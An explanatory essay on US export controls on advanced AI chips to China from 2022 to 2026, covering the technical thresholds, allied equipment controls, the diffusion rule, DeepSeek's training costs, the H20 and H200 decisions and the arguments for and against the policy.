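# US export controls on advanced AI chips to China: the case for them, the case against, and whether they work

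## The first controls, 2022 to 2024: what was banned and why

Since October 2022, the United States has used licensing rules to restrict the sale to China of the chips that companies use to train and run advanced artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Their stated purpose is to keep China's armed forces and security services from using American technology to build better weapons and surveillance systems. The rules also cover the machines that make these chips and, since December 2024, a type of memory the chips depend on.

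### Chips, chipmakers and licences

An AI chip is a processor that does thousands of multiplications and additions in parallel. Training a language model takes a vast number of these operations, because the model consists of billions of numbers, and training repeatedly runs data through them, measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly. One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips, which must constantly pass intermediate results to each other. Training speed therefore depends on how fast the chips exchange data, as well as how fast each one does arithmetic and reads from its own memory.

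Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and its American rival AMD is a distant second. Neither company manufactures the chips itself. Both send their designs to TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan. TSMC makes Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon. Nvidia (2022) announced the chip seven months before the first controls. TSMC buys its chipmaking machines from a few American, Dutch and Japanese firms.

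A US exporter who wants to ship a sensitive product first looks it up on the Commerce Control List. The product's entry and its destination together determine whether the sale needs a licence. If it does, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application with other agencies. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its merits, while under a presumption of denial they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. A separate Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence.

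TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan, so a rule covering only goods shipped from the United States would miss it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore uses foreign direct product rules, which extend US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. BIS explains in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that each such rule applies only to a specific combination of products, destinations, buyers or uses. Kendler (2022), the Commerce official responsible for the 2022 controls, told exporters in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the controls also cover chips designed by Chinese companies. A Chinese company needs a licence to have TSMC make a chip it has designed that exceeds the limits.

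### The 2022 limits and the chips that slipped under them

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a new entry on the control list for chips that met two conditions at once:

- **Processing power:** peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to 4,800 or more.
- **Chip-to-chip bandwidth:** the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

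Bit length is the number of binary digits that each number occupies. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, so multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length puts speeds quoted at 8 and 16 bits on the same scale. Most applications to export the restricted chips to China faced a presumption of denial.

BIS set the threshold just low enough to cover the A100, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100. According to Nvidia, the A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 312 multiplied by the 16-bit length is 4,992. Its chip-to-chip bandwidth was exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia and AMD had disclosed some weeks before the rule that government letters required them to seek licences for the A100, the H100 and AMD's MI250.

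The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could make a chip legal by reducing its bandwidth alone. The A800, which it began selling in China in late 2022, was an A100 with its connections slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023, with 400 instead of the H100's 900. Both kept the arithmetic speed that matters for AI. Slower connections delay large training runs because chips wait longer for each other's results, but engineers can arrange the work so that less data has to travel. A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that chips outside the controls "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

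### The October 2023 rule and the H20

The new rule dropped the bandwidth condition altogether. It kept the 4,800 line under a new name, total processing performance (TPP), and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. For chips that manufacturers design or market for data centres, the thresholds were these:

| Level of control | Condition | Effect on sales to China |
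|---|---|---|
| Upper | TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Upper | TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 5.92 or more | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Lower | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800, and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Exporter may notify BIS and ship if BIS does not object |
| Lower | TPP of 1,600 or more, and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Exporter may notify BIS and ship if BIS does not object |

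BIS included density to stop buyers from getting around the rule with a larger number of smaller chips that together equal a banned one, a workaround it expected. Suppose a company cut the H100 design into four. Each quarter would have a TPP of about 3,958, below 4,800, but the same density as the whole chip, far above 5.92. Splitting the design into ten would bring each piece below 1,600 and out of the rule, but the buyer would then need ten chips, and all the connections between them, to replace one.

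The H100 shows how to do the calculation. Nvidia lists its speed as 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that speeds up the arithmetic by skipping some zeros, and Nvidia notes on its data sheet that the speed is half as high without it. The rule counts only the speed without sparsity, so the number to use is 1,979. The official formula also has a factor of two, because it starts from combined multiply-and-add steps. Data sheets already count each of those steps as two operations, so the published figure goes in as it stands:

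- TPP: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- Performance density: 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4

The H100's scores are more than three times both upper limits. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, and the A800 has the same TPP as the A100, 4,992, so the new rule covered the H800 and A800 as well.

Nvidia responded with the H20. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists its speed as 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits. Either figure gives a TPP of 2,368. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives its density as 2.9, which matches 2,368 divided by the H100's die area of 814 square millimetres. Nvidia had kept the large H100 die and disabled much of it, and the disabled part still counts as area, which lowers the density.

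The H20 therefore fell outside every category in the table. Its TPP was 32 points, or just over one per cent, below 2,400. It exceeded 1,600, but at that level the rule covered only chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia needed neither a licence nor a notification. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* described the company as "perfectly straddling the line".

The H20's peak arithmetic speed is about 15 per cent of the H100's, a severe handicap for training. Running a finished model is often limited by memory speed instead, because the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory to produce each new word. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes per second against the H100's 3.35, and the 2023 rule did not limit memory speed. SemiAnalysis estimated that the H20 was more than 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models. BIS had written its thresholds around training,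 and the H20 remained on sale until Washington stopped sales in April 2025.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to a long list of countries through which chips might reach China, generally with a presumption of approval, and to companies with Chinese parents, wherever they were. BIS had read reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centres abroad. The rule did not restrict renting chips through cloud computing services, on which BIS only asked for comments.

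### Chipmaking equipment and the need for allies

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024) describes the controls as intended to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to manufacture them. A ban on purchases alone would achieve little if Chinese factories could make equivalent chips.

The October 2022 rule pursued the manufacturing aim partly by requiring licences for certain advanced tools that only American firms made. It also barred unlicensed exports of any US tools or components to Chinese factories producing chips beyond set technical levels. Kendler listed these levels as processors with the three-dimensional transistors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or less, and flash memory with 128 layers or more. US citizens and residents needed a licence to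 support such factories even when the goods were not American. Chinese firms trying to build their own chipmaking machines lost access to American parts.

American companies do not make everything a chip factory needs. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and its only competitor in the next best kind, immersion lithography, is Japan's Nikon. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, competes with American firms in several other steps of chipmaking. If Washington acted alone, Chinese factories could keep buying Dutch lithography machines and replace some American tools with Japanese ones, so US firms would lose sales with little effect on China.

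In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding but did not publish its text. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines in September. It had already kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China by withholding a licence.

Japan and the Netherlands adopted narrower controls than the United States. Japan did not name China as the target. Neither country adopted a restriction like the American one on what citizens may do, and both let their companies keep servicing machines already in Chinese factories. The Dutch threshold also left out some older immersion machines, which can print finer features than they are rated for if the factory exposes each layer several times. The United States used its own rules to block those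 machines from advanced Chinese factories in October 2023, and the Netherlands took over their licensing only in September 2024. The commercial stakes were high, since China accounted for nearly half of ASML's sales of new systems in early 2024.

In December 2024 the Biden administration tried to close the remaining gaps. BIS had found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign-made equipment that relied on American technology, so it wrote two more foreign direct product rules. One covered particular advanced tools going to China, and the other covered a wider range of tools going to selected companies on the Entity List. BIS reasoned that practically every chip factory in the world uses some American equipment, so exporters should treat any listed foreign machine containing even one chip as potentially covered.

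The foreign direct product rule gave Washington leverage over its allies, though countries with equivalent controls of their own were largely exempt. CISTEC (2025), a Japanese body that advises exporters on security controls, counted 33 exempt countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) described the rule's effect as "de facto compliance" by other nations. The same package added 140 companies to the Entity List and extended the controls to over 20 more types of manufacturing tool.

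### High-bandwidth memory

The December 2024 package also covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Without it, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting. BIS noted that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM, so restricting it could slow Chinese production even where a factory could make the processor.

The limit is a memory bandwidth density of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. BIS used density for the same reason as in 2023, so that manufacturers could not avoid the limit by supplying more, smaller stacks. It also rewrote its definition of advanced DRAM, because the old one depended on how finely a factory printed its circuits and missed the gains from stacking memory in layers.

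The control applied to HBM sold as a separate product. Memory already packaged with a processor came under the rules for the processor. Nvidia could therefore still sell Chinese customers the H20, which contained 96 gigabytes of HBM, while a memory maker needed a licence to sell the same stacks to a Chinese chip designer. For a time, the rule pushed Chinese buyers towards the American product.

### The case for the controls

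Biden officials presented the policy as a break with the past. Kendler cited a September 2022 speech in which Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, argued that a "relative" advantage in foundational technologies was no longer enough and that the United States should seek "as large of a lead as possible". A fixed threshold serves that goal well. In 2022 the best chip China could freely buy was only slightly behind the A100, but the gap widens with each new generation of American chips.

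The military argument began with BIS's claim that China used computing to model nuclear explosions, design hypersonic missiles, speed up military planning and carry out mass surveillance. China was also pursuing "military-civil fusion", a strategy of removing barriers between its commercial and defence industries. The older approach required exporters to refuse a sale if they knew the goods would go to a weapons programme. Exporters would seldom know this if a civilian company could pass chips or results to the army, so BIS concluded that only a countrywide rule would work.

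This reasoning is strong on why the old approach leaked but weaker on how much military harm the chips in question caused. BIS listed Chinese organisations that it linked to weapons work, including supercomputing centres, but it did not show that large AI models trained on A100s had given China's forces a particular capability. Supercomputers and weapons design were a large part of the rationale in 2022. A year later BIS emphasised "frontier" AI models, and by December 2024 it was also warning that such models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. The later argument rests more on what AI may become than on what China's army was already doing with it.

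The best-known account of how the controls fit together is *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) by Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It describes four barriers, each of which blocks a way around another. China cannot buy the best AI chips. It needs American software to design its own, American machines to manufacture them, and American components to build those machines. Allen called this a policy of "strangling with an intent to kill", aimed at large segments of China's technology industry. Officials used much milder language, and Kendler stressed that BIS had drawn the rules narrowly to spare ordinary commerce. Both descriptions are fair, because the list of banned products was short but China had no ready replacement for them.

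Allen's argument also implies that the barriers work only if no other country supplies what the United States withholds, so he devoted much of his later CSIS papers to the Netherlands and Japan.

### The early objections

BIS received 43 sets of comments on the 2022 rule, and its replies in the 2023 rule are a good record of the early dispute. Many complaints were practical. One commenter thought that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule, and that smaller firms would refuse legitimate sales to be safe. Others objected that BIS had consulted too little and had given companies too little time to prepare. BIS simplified some of the calculations but defended acting quickly. It argued that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on the equipment it meant to deny them. Chinese buyers had that kind of opportunity in the months before the Dutch and Japanese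 controls took effect.

The economic objection is that the controls may eventually weaken the industry they are meant to keep ahead, because chip companies use sales of current products to fund the next generation. *How Restricting Trade with China Could End US Semiconductor Leadership* (2020), by Antonio Varas and Raj Varadarajan of the Boston Consulting Group, estimated that a complete ban on chip sales to China would cost American firms 37 per cent of their revenue. But the 2022 rule left most American chips legal to sell. Nvidia, the company with most at stake, told investors in October 2023 that it expected no meaningful near-term loss because demand elsewhere was so strong. That answers the objection only while chips are in short supply. China had been providing roughly a fifth to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and losing a market of that size would matter more once supply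 caught up.

Critics also expected foreign competitors to replace American suppliers. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that products from other countries, including China, would fill the gap. Trade economists such as Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics had raised a similar concern about earlier US chip controls: when one country restricts sales alone, its customers have a reason to buy elsewhere and its suppliers have a reason to do without its technology. BIS said it shared the concern about controls that put American firms at a disadvantage. Defenders of the controls had a good reply in the case of AI chips, since any serious foreign rival would need a manufacturer that used American tools, and the foreign direct product rule would apply. The critics were more nearly right about chipmaking equipment. BIS itself found in 2024 that Chinese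 companies had continued to buy foreign machines, much as the critics had predicted.

The last objection was that the controls would create the competitor they were meant to hold back. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the *Financial Times* in May 2023 that if China could not buy American chips, it would build its own. Defenders replied that China would do so anyway. BIS pointed out that Chinese leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades and had directed companies to commit large resources to it. Yet in the same document, BIS described China's new factories and its funding for domestic toolmakers as responses to the controls.

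Beijing wanted self-sufficiency in chips before the controls, but Chinese technology companies still bought Nvidia's chips because they were better and came with mature software. That left domestic designers short of customers. The controls gave the technology companies a commercial reason to buy Chinese chips. Whether the controls were worth that drawback depends on how long the limits on equipment and memory could keep Chinese manufacturers from meeting the new demand.

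## 2025: DeepSeek, the end of the diffusion rule, and the H20 reversal

### The AI diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world. Earlier rules had covered China and the countries through which chips were likely to reach it. The new one, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion or "diffusion rule", put every country into one of three tiers, which the law firm Covington lists in full:

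| Tier | Countries | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost no limits for companies based there |
| Middle | All others, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | A cap for each country, with exceptions |
| Bottom | China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial, as before |

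BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), so a newer chip used up more of the allowance than an older one. Each middle-tier country could import 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap equalled about 49,900 H100s, which the White House (2025) rounded to 50,000. A government that signed a technology-security agreement with Washington could double its country's cap. A small buyer could import 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without reducing its country's allowance.

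Companies that BIS had vetted could obtain chips for large data centres through a separate route. A company based in the top tier, such as Microsoft, could apply to build anywhere outside the bottom tier. It could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the top tier, and less than 7 per cent in any one country there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). A middle-tier company could apply for the equivalent of 320,000 chips by the end of 2027. Chips obtained through this route did not count towards the host country's cap. In return, data centre owners had to meet the security standards that the US government applies to its own sensitive data.

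The rule also covered model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training, so chip controls alone could not keep a finished American model out of China. The rule required a licence to export the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them. BIS would deny licences by default for countries outside the top tier.

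Supporters of the diffusion rule argued that if a ban covered only China, Chinese buyers could still get chips through other countries. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, warned in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that any delay would give China time to smuggle chips this way. It also feared that AI data centres would move abroad, as chip factories had. The US share of world chip production had fallen from 40 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent.

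Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Oracle's executive vice-president, Ken Glueck (2025), argued that banks, hospitals and shops used most AI chips abroad for ordinary work. He predicted that the rule would shrink the market for American chip firms by 80 per cent and hand it to China, but he gave no calculation, and Chinese firms had few chips to spare for export. He was more persuasive in arguing that nobody can hide a data centre big enough to train a frontier model, because it draws so much power. BIS could therefore have regulated only data centres of that size. A rule that narrow would not have stopped smugglers from moving chips in small consignments, or Chinese companies from renting them openly.

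Allied governments objected to the ranking. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists 17 EU member states outside the top tier, and members of the parliament complained that this split the single market. The European commissioners' *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

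### Non-enforcement and the Gulf deals

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told his officials not to enforce it. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had "downgraded" to the second tier. It also promised a replacement. The formal repeal came much later.

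The restrictions on China stayed in force. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes three warnings BIS issued on the same day. Using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without a licence. Supplying chips to a foreign cloud company could require a licence if the supplier knew the company would train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes. BIS also gave exporters a list of signs that a buyer might be a smuggler, such as a residential delivery address.

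The administration replaced the caps with country-by-country negotiations, beginning in the Gulf that same week. Nvidia agreed to supply 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, as the first part of a plan for several hundred thousand. President Trump and the UAE's president announced a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with close ties to the state, and the rest to American companies operating there. G42's share alone would have exhausted the UAE's ordinary allowance under the diffusion rule within six months, though G42 could have applied for trusted status. Approvals came slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized Humain and G42 to each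 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that the Gulf states would build data centres in any case and would turn to Huawei if Washington refused them. He dismissed the risk of smuggling, saying that the server racks weigh about two tonnes and an inspector can count them. But counting racks does not show who is using them remotely. Critics in both parties also pointed to G42's past dealings with Huawei and asked why the United States should place so much strategic computing power under governments it does not control. Huawei was unlikely to supply the Gulf with many chips in the short run. Kessler himself told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025 and would deliver most or all of them inside China. The Gulf's money and electricity were a better reason for the deals, because American AI companies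 were short of both.

### DeepSeek's chips and costs

On 20 January 2025, a week after BIS issued the diffusion rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that gave critics of the controls their best evidence yet. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a well-known mathematics competition, against 79.2 per cent for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek, an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer, built R1 from V3, a model it had released in December 2024, by adding a stage of training that rewards correct answers in mathematics and programming.

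In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company stated that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the chip that Nvidia designed to fit the 2022 limits. It published R1's costs later, in a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
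| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| **R1, on top of V3** | **147,000** | **$0.294 million** |

The chip-hours are credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from V3's size and training data that the run should have taken about 2.5 million hours. Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar quality, took 30.84 million hours on the better H100, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Much of the difference comes from V3's "mixture of experts" design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each fragment of text. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters.

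The dollar figure is much less informative, because it estimates only the cost of renting the chips for one successful training run. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. At that price, about $20,000 each, the 2,048 chips in the V3 cluster would have cost about $41 million.

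Two interpretations of these facts appeared within days. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued one of them, that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. The V3 report offers some support for this. One common training method splits each layer of a model across several chips and needs the fast connections that the H800 lacked. DeepSeek saved enough memory to avoid that method, and it scheduled the work so that chips calculated while data was still travelling. But the connections between its servers were slower still, and American companies have that problem too. V3 also gained from 8-bit arithmetic and the mixture-of-experts design, which save money on any chip.

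The other reading is that DeepSeek built its models with chips that the controls had not yet blocked. Its H800s could be legally exported to China until October 2023, and it had acquired 10,000 A100s before the first rule. V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 bandwidth limit was badly designed, as BIS had already conceded, but it provides little evidence about the stricter rule that replaced it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

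Some of the evidence for this second reading is weaker than its supporters suggest. Anthropic quoted Liang's estimate that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much compute as Americans for the same result, but he was estimating how efficiently they used compute, and he did so before V3. Anthropic also cited figures from Epoch AI, a research group, showing that since late 2021 American developers had increased their training compute fivefold a year and Chinese developers only threefold. That period began almost a year before the first controls, so something else must have started the slowdown. The record shows that DeepSeek wanted more chips but did very well without them.

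### Amodei's case for tighter controls

In late January, Amodei answered the critics in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He began with scaling, the pattern that spending more on training produces steadily better models. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Better methods then reduce the cost of reaching any given level of performance, by his guess about fourfold a year. Companies respond by spending as much as before, or more, to get a better model.

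He applied this to V3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, his own company's model, had cost "a few $10M's" to train nine to twelve months earlier, so by early 2025 an equally good model should have cost three or four times less. He judged V3 to be worse by about a factor of two in compute, so a cost roughly eight times lower would have been normal. He concluded that V3 was on the trend "at best". R1 impressed him less. Training by reward was new, and small sums still bought large gains, so several companies could do it cheaply if they had a good base model. DeepSeek later reported spending $294,000 on this stage, which supports his view.

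Amodei expected that building AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, both countries would have such systems, and China might turn more of its effort to military uses. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would lead, at least for a time. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but not $100 billion, so DeepSeek's tens of thousands of chips were weak evidence of whether controls could stop China from getting millions. He also wanted the H20 banned.

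The best reply to Amodei uses his own numbers. Suppose China has a tenth of America's compute and methods improve fourfold a year for everyone. China then reaches today's American level in about 1.7 years, since 4 to the power of 1.7 is roughly 10, so the controls only delay it. Amodei partly concedes this, but suggests that a temporary lead could become permanent because AI systems will help to build better ones. The case for accepting the drawbacks of the controls depends heavily on that possibility. A critic can also object to his treatment of smuggling. He takes DeepSeek's mixed collection of chips as a sign that the controls worked, yet he thinks that some of them were probably smuggled H100s. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had complied with the rules.

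Anthropic competes with DeepSeek for customers and with other AI developers for chips, so it gains commercially if Chinese rivals cannot buy advanced chips. Amodei did not discuss that interest, though he wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries.

### Huang's case against them

In May 2025 Jensen Huang backed his warning of two years earlier with figures, telling reporters in Taipei that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent in about four years. AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025) quotes him as saying that the controls gave local companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support to accelerate their development".

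Huang gave investors the rest of the argument a week later. Programmers write AI software for a particular kind of chip, and most of them use CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Huang said half of the world's AI researchers were in China. If they have to write for Huawei's chips instead, their software will run best on those chips, and customers in other countries will have a reason to buy them. He concluded, according to The Decoder, that "the platform that wins China is positioned to lead globally." Meanwhile, Huawei takes the sales Nvidia loses, in a market Nvidia valued at $50 billion.

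Defenders of the controls have a strong answer if Huawei can sell every chip it makes, as Kessler's testimony implied. A ban on Nvidia's chips then brings Huawei few extra sales in the short run, while each Nvidia chip sold to China adds to the country's total. Nvidia expected to sell about $8 billion of H20s in a single quarter. At the usual price of $12,000 to $15,000, that is more than 500,000 chips, compared with Huawei's 200,000 in a year, although an H20 does much less arithmetic than Huawei's best chip. Huang's argument becomes stronger as Huawei's output grows, because Huawei's sales will then depend on demand. He can also fairly say that a guaranteed home market makes it easier for Huawei to invest in that growth.

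He has a clear financial interest, since China provided 17 per cent of Nvidia's revenue when the diffusion rule appeared, according to Fortune (2025). He may still be right about software, because Nvidia is well placed to know how much its position depends on programmers' habits.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

The Trump administration at first sided with Amodei. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit just under the 2023 limits, but on 9 April 2025 the administration told the company that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China, or any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. Officials cited the risk that Chinese buyers would put the chips into supercomputers. Models like R1 had made the H20 more valuable because they generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the chip's fast memory suits that.

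Nvidia could not sell the stock elsewhere. It warned of a $5.5 billion loss on inventory and purchase commitments, but the actual charge was $4.5 billion. CRN's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Decries US Export Curbs* reports that Nvidia was also unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose $8 billion in the next.

On 14 July, after Huang had lobbied the president in person, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade agreement under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. Sacks, like Huang, argued that a ban would give Huawei the whole Chinese market and the income to compete abroad.

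These explanations are hard to reconcile. A chip is unlikely to be both too weak to matter and good enough to keep Chinese developers using it, and SemiAnalysis estimated that the H20 ran language models faster than the banned H100. If officials used the ban to bargain for magnets, either the security case for it was weaker than they claimed in April, or they gave up a real security benefit in exchange. Twenty security specialists and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged Lutnick to reverse the decision to allow H20 sales.

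At the end of July, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the H20 contained a hidden means of tracking or disabling it, which Nvidia denied. They then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, which was much of what the critics wanted. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) still described Nvidia as "mostly locked out" of China, because Beijing was protecting local suppliers even from chips that Washington allowed. This weakens the claim that American sales would hold back Huawei, since China's government could limit those sales. Huang's defenders can answer that Beijing had learned from three months of ban and reversal not to depend on an American supplier.

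### The 15 per cent agreement and the law

In August 2025 Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from Chinese sales of the H20 and AMD's equivalent, the MI308, in return for the licences. He said he had asked for 20 per cent and that Huang had bargained him down.

The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbour charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo and not with the exporter's use of the harbour. A charge set as a percentage of sales has the same defect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues licences, also forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an application.

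The government could argue that the companies agreed to pay, so the arrangement is a contract, not a tax. But neither company could sell without a licence, and courts are wary of officials who make a permit conditional on giving up a constitutional protection. The government could also argue that the payment depends on sales and so is not a fee for considering an application. That reading fits the statute's wording but would leave the ban with little purpose. On the constitutional claim, the government has a better defence, because TSMC makes the H20 in Taiwan and a chip shipped from there to China has never left an American state. That defence doesn't address the statutory claim.

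A court may never decide the question. Nvidia and AMD have the clearest right to sue, but they wanted the licences, and suing would put them at risk. Members of Congress and ordinary taxpayers usually cannot show the personal injury that federal courts require. Shareholders could sue the directors on a company's behalf, but they would have to show that the directors committed serious misconduct in making a decision that reopened a large market.

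The sums at stake were also small. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October, so the government's 15 per cent share would have been $7.5 million. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, had told investors in late August that the government had not issued any regulation putting the 15 per cent into effect. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in December that her company was ready to pay, but neither company had disclosed a payment by the end of 2025. The administration used an import tariff instead for its later 25 per cent charge on H200 sales.

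## December 2025 to December 2026: H200 sales, smuggling and the remote access rule

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China if the government received 25 per cent. He had met President Xi Jinping about five weeks earlier, and Huang had lobbied Trump for months. He did not include Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips.

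Allowing sales of the H200 was a far larger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 does as many calculations per second as the H100 and nearly seven times as many as the H20, and it reads memory faster than either.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Nvidia still needed a licence, but BIS would now review applications case by case, without presuming denial, if the chip fell below two limits:

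| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit** | **21,000** | **6,500** | |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The rule also capped quantities. For each chip model, the total TPP a company shipped to China and Macau could not exceed half the total it had shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Nvidia could therefore send China one H200 for every two it had sold there. The count started from the chip's launch, so earlier American sales gave Nvidia a large allowance from the first day. A chip designed only for China could not qualify, because it would have no American sales.

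Exporters had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers needed. An independent laboratory had to test, in the United States, a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips matched the application. The Chinese buyer had to explain how it would keep military users from using the chips remotely, and the exporter had to give BIS a list of remote customers from China and seven other places. Much of this information comes from the buyer, and American officials need Beijing's cooperation to inspect a data centre in China.

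BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so Alibaba could hope for a licence to install H200s in Hangzhou but not in Singapore.

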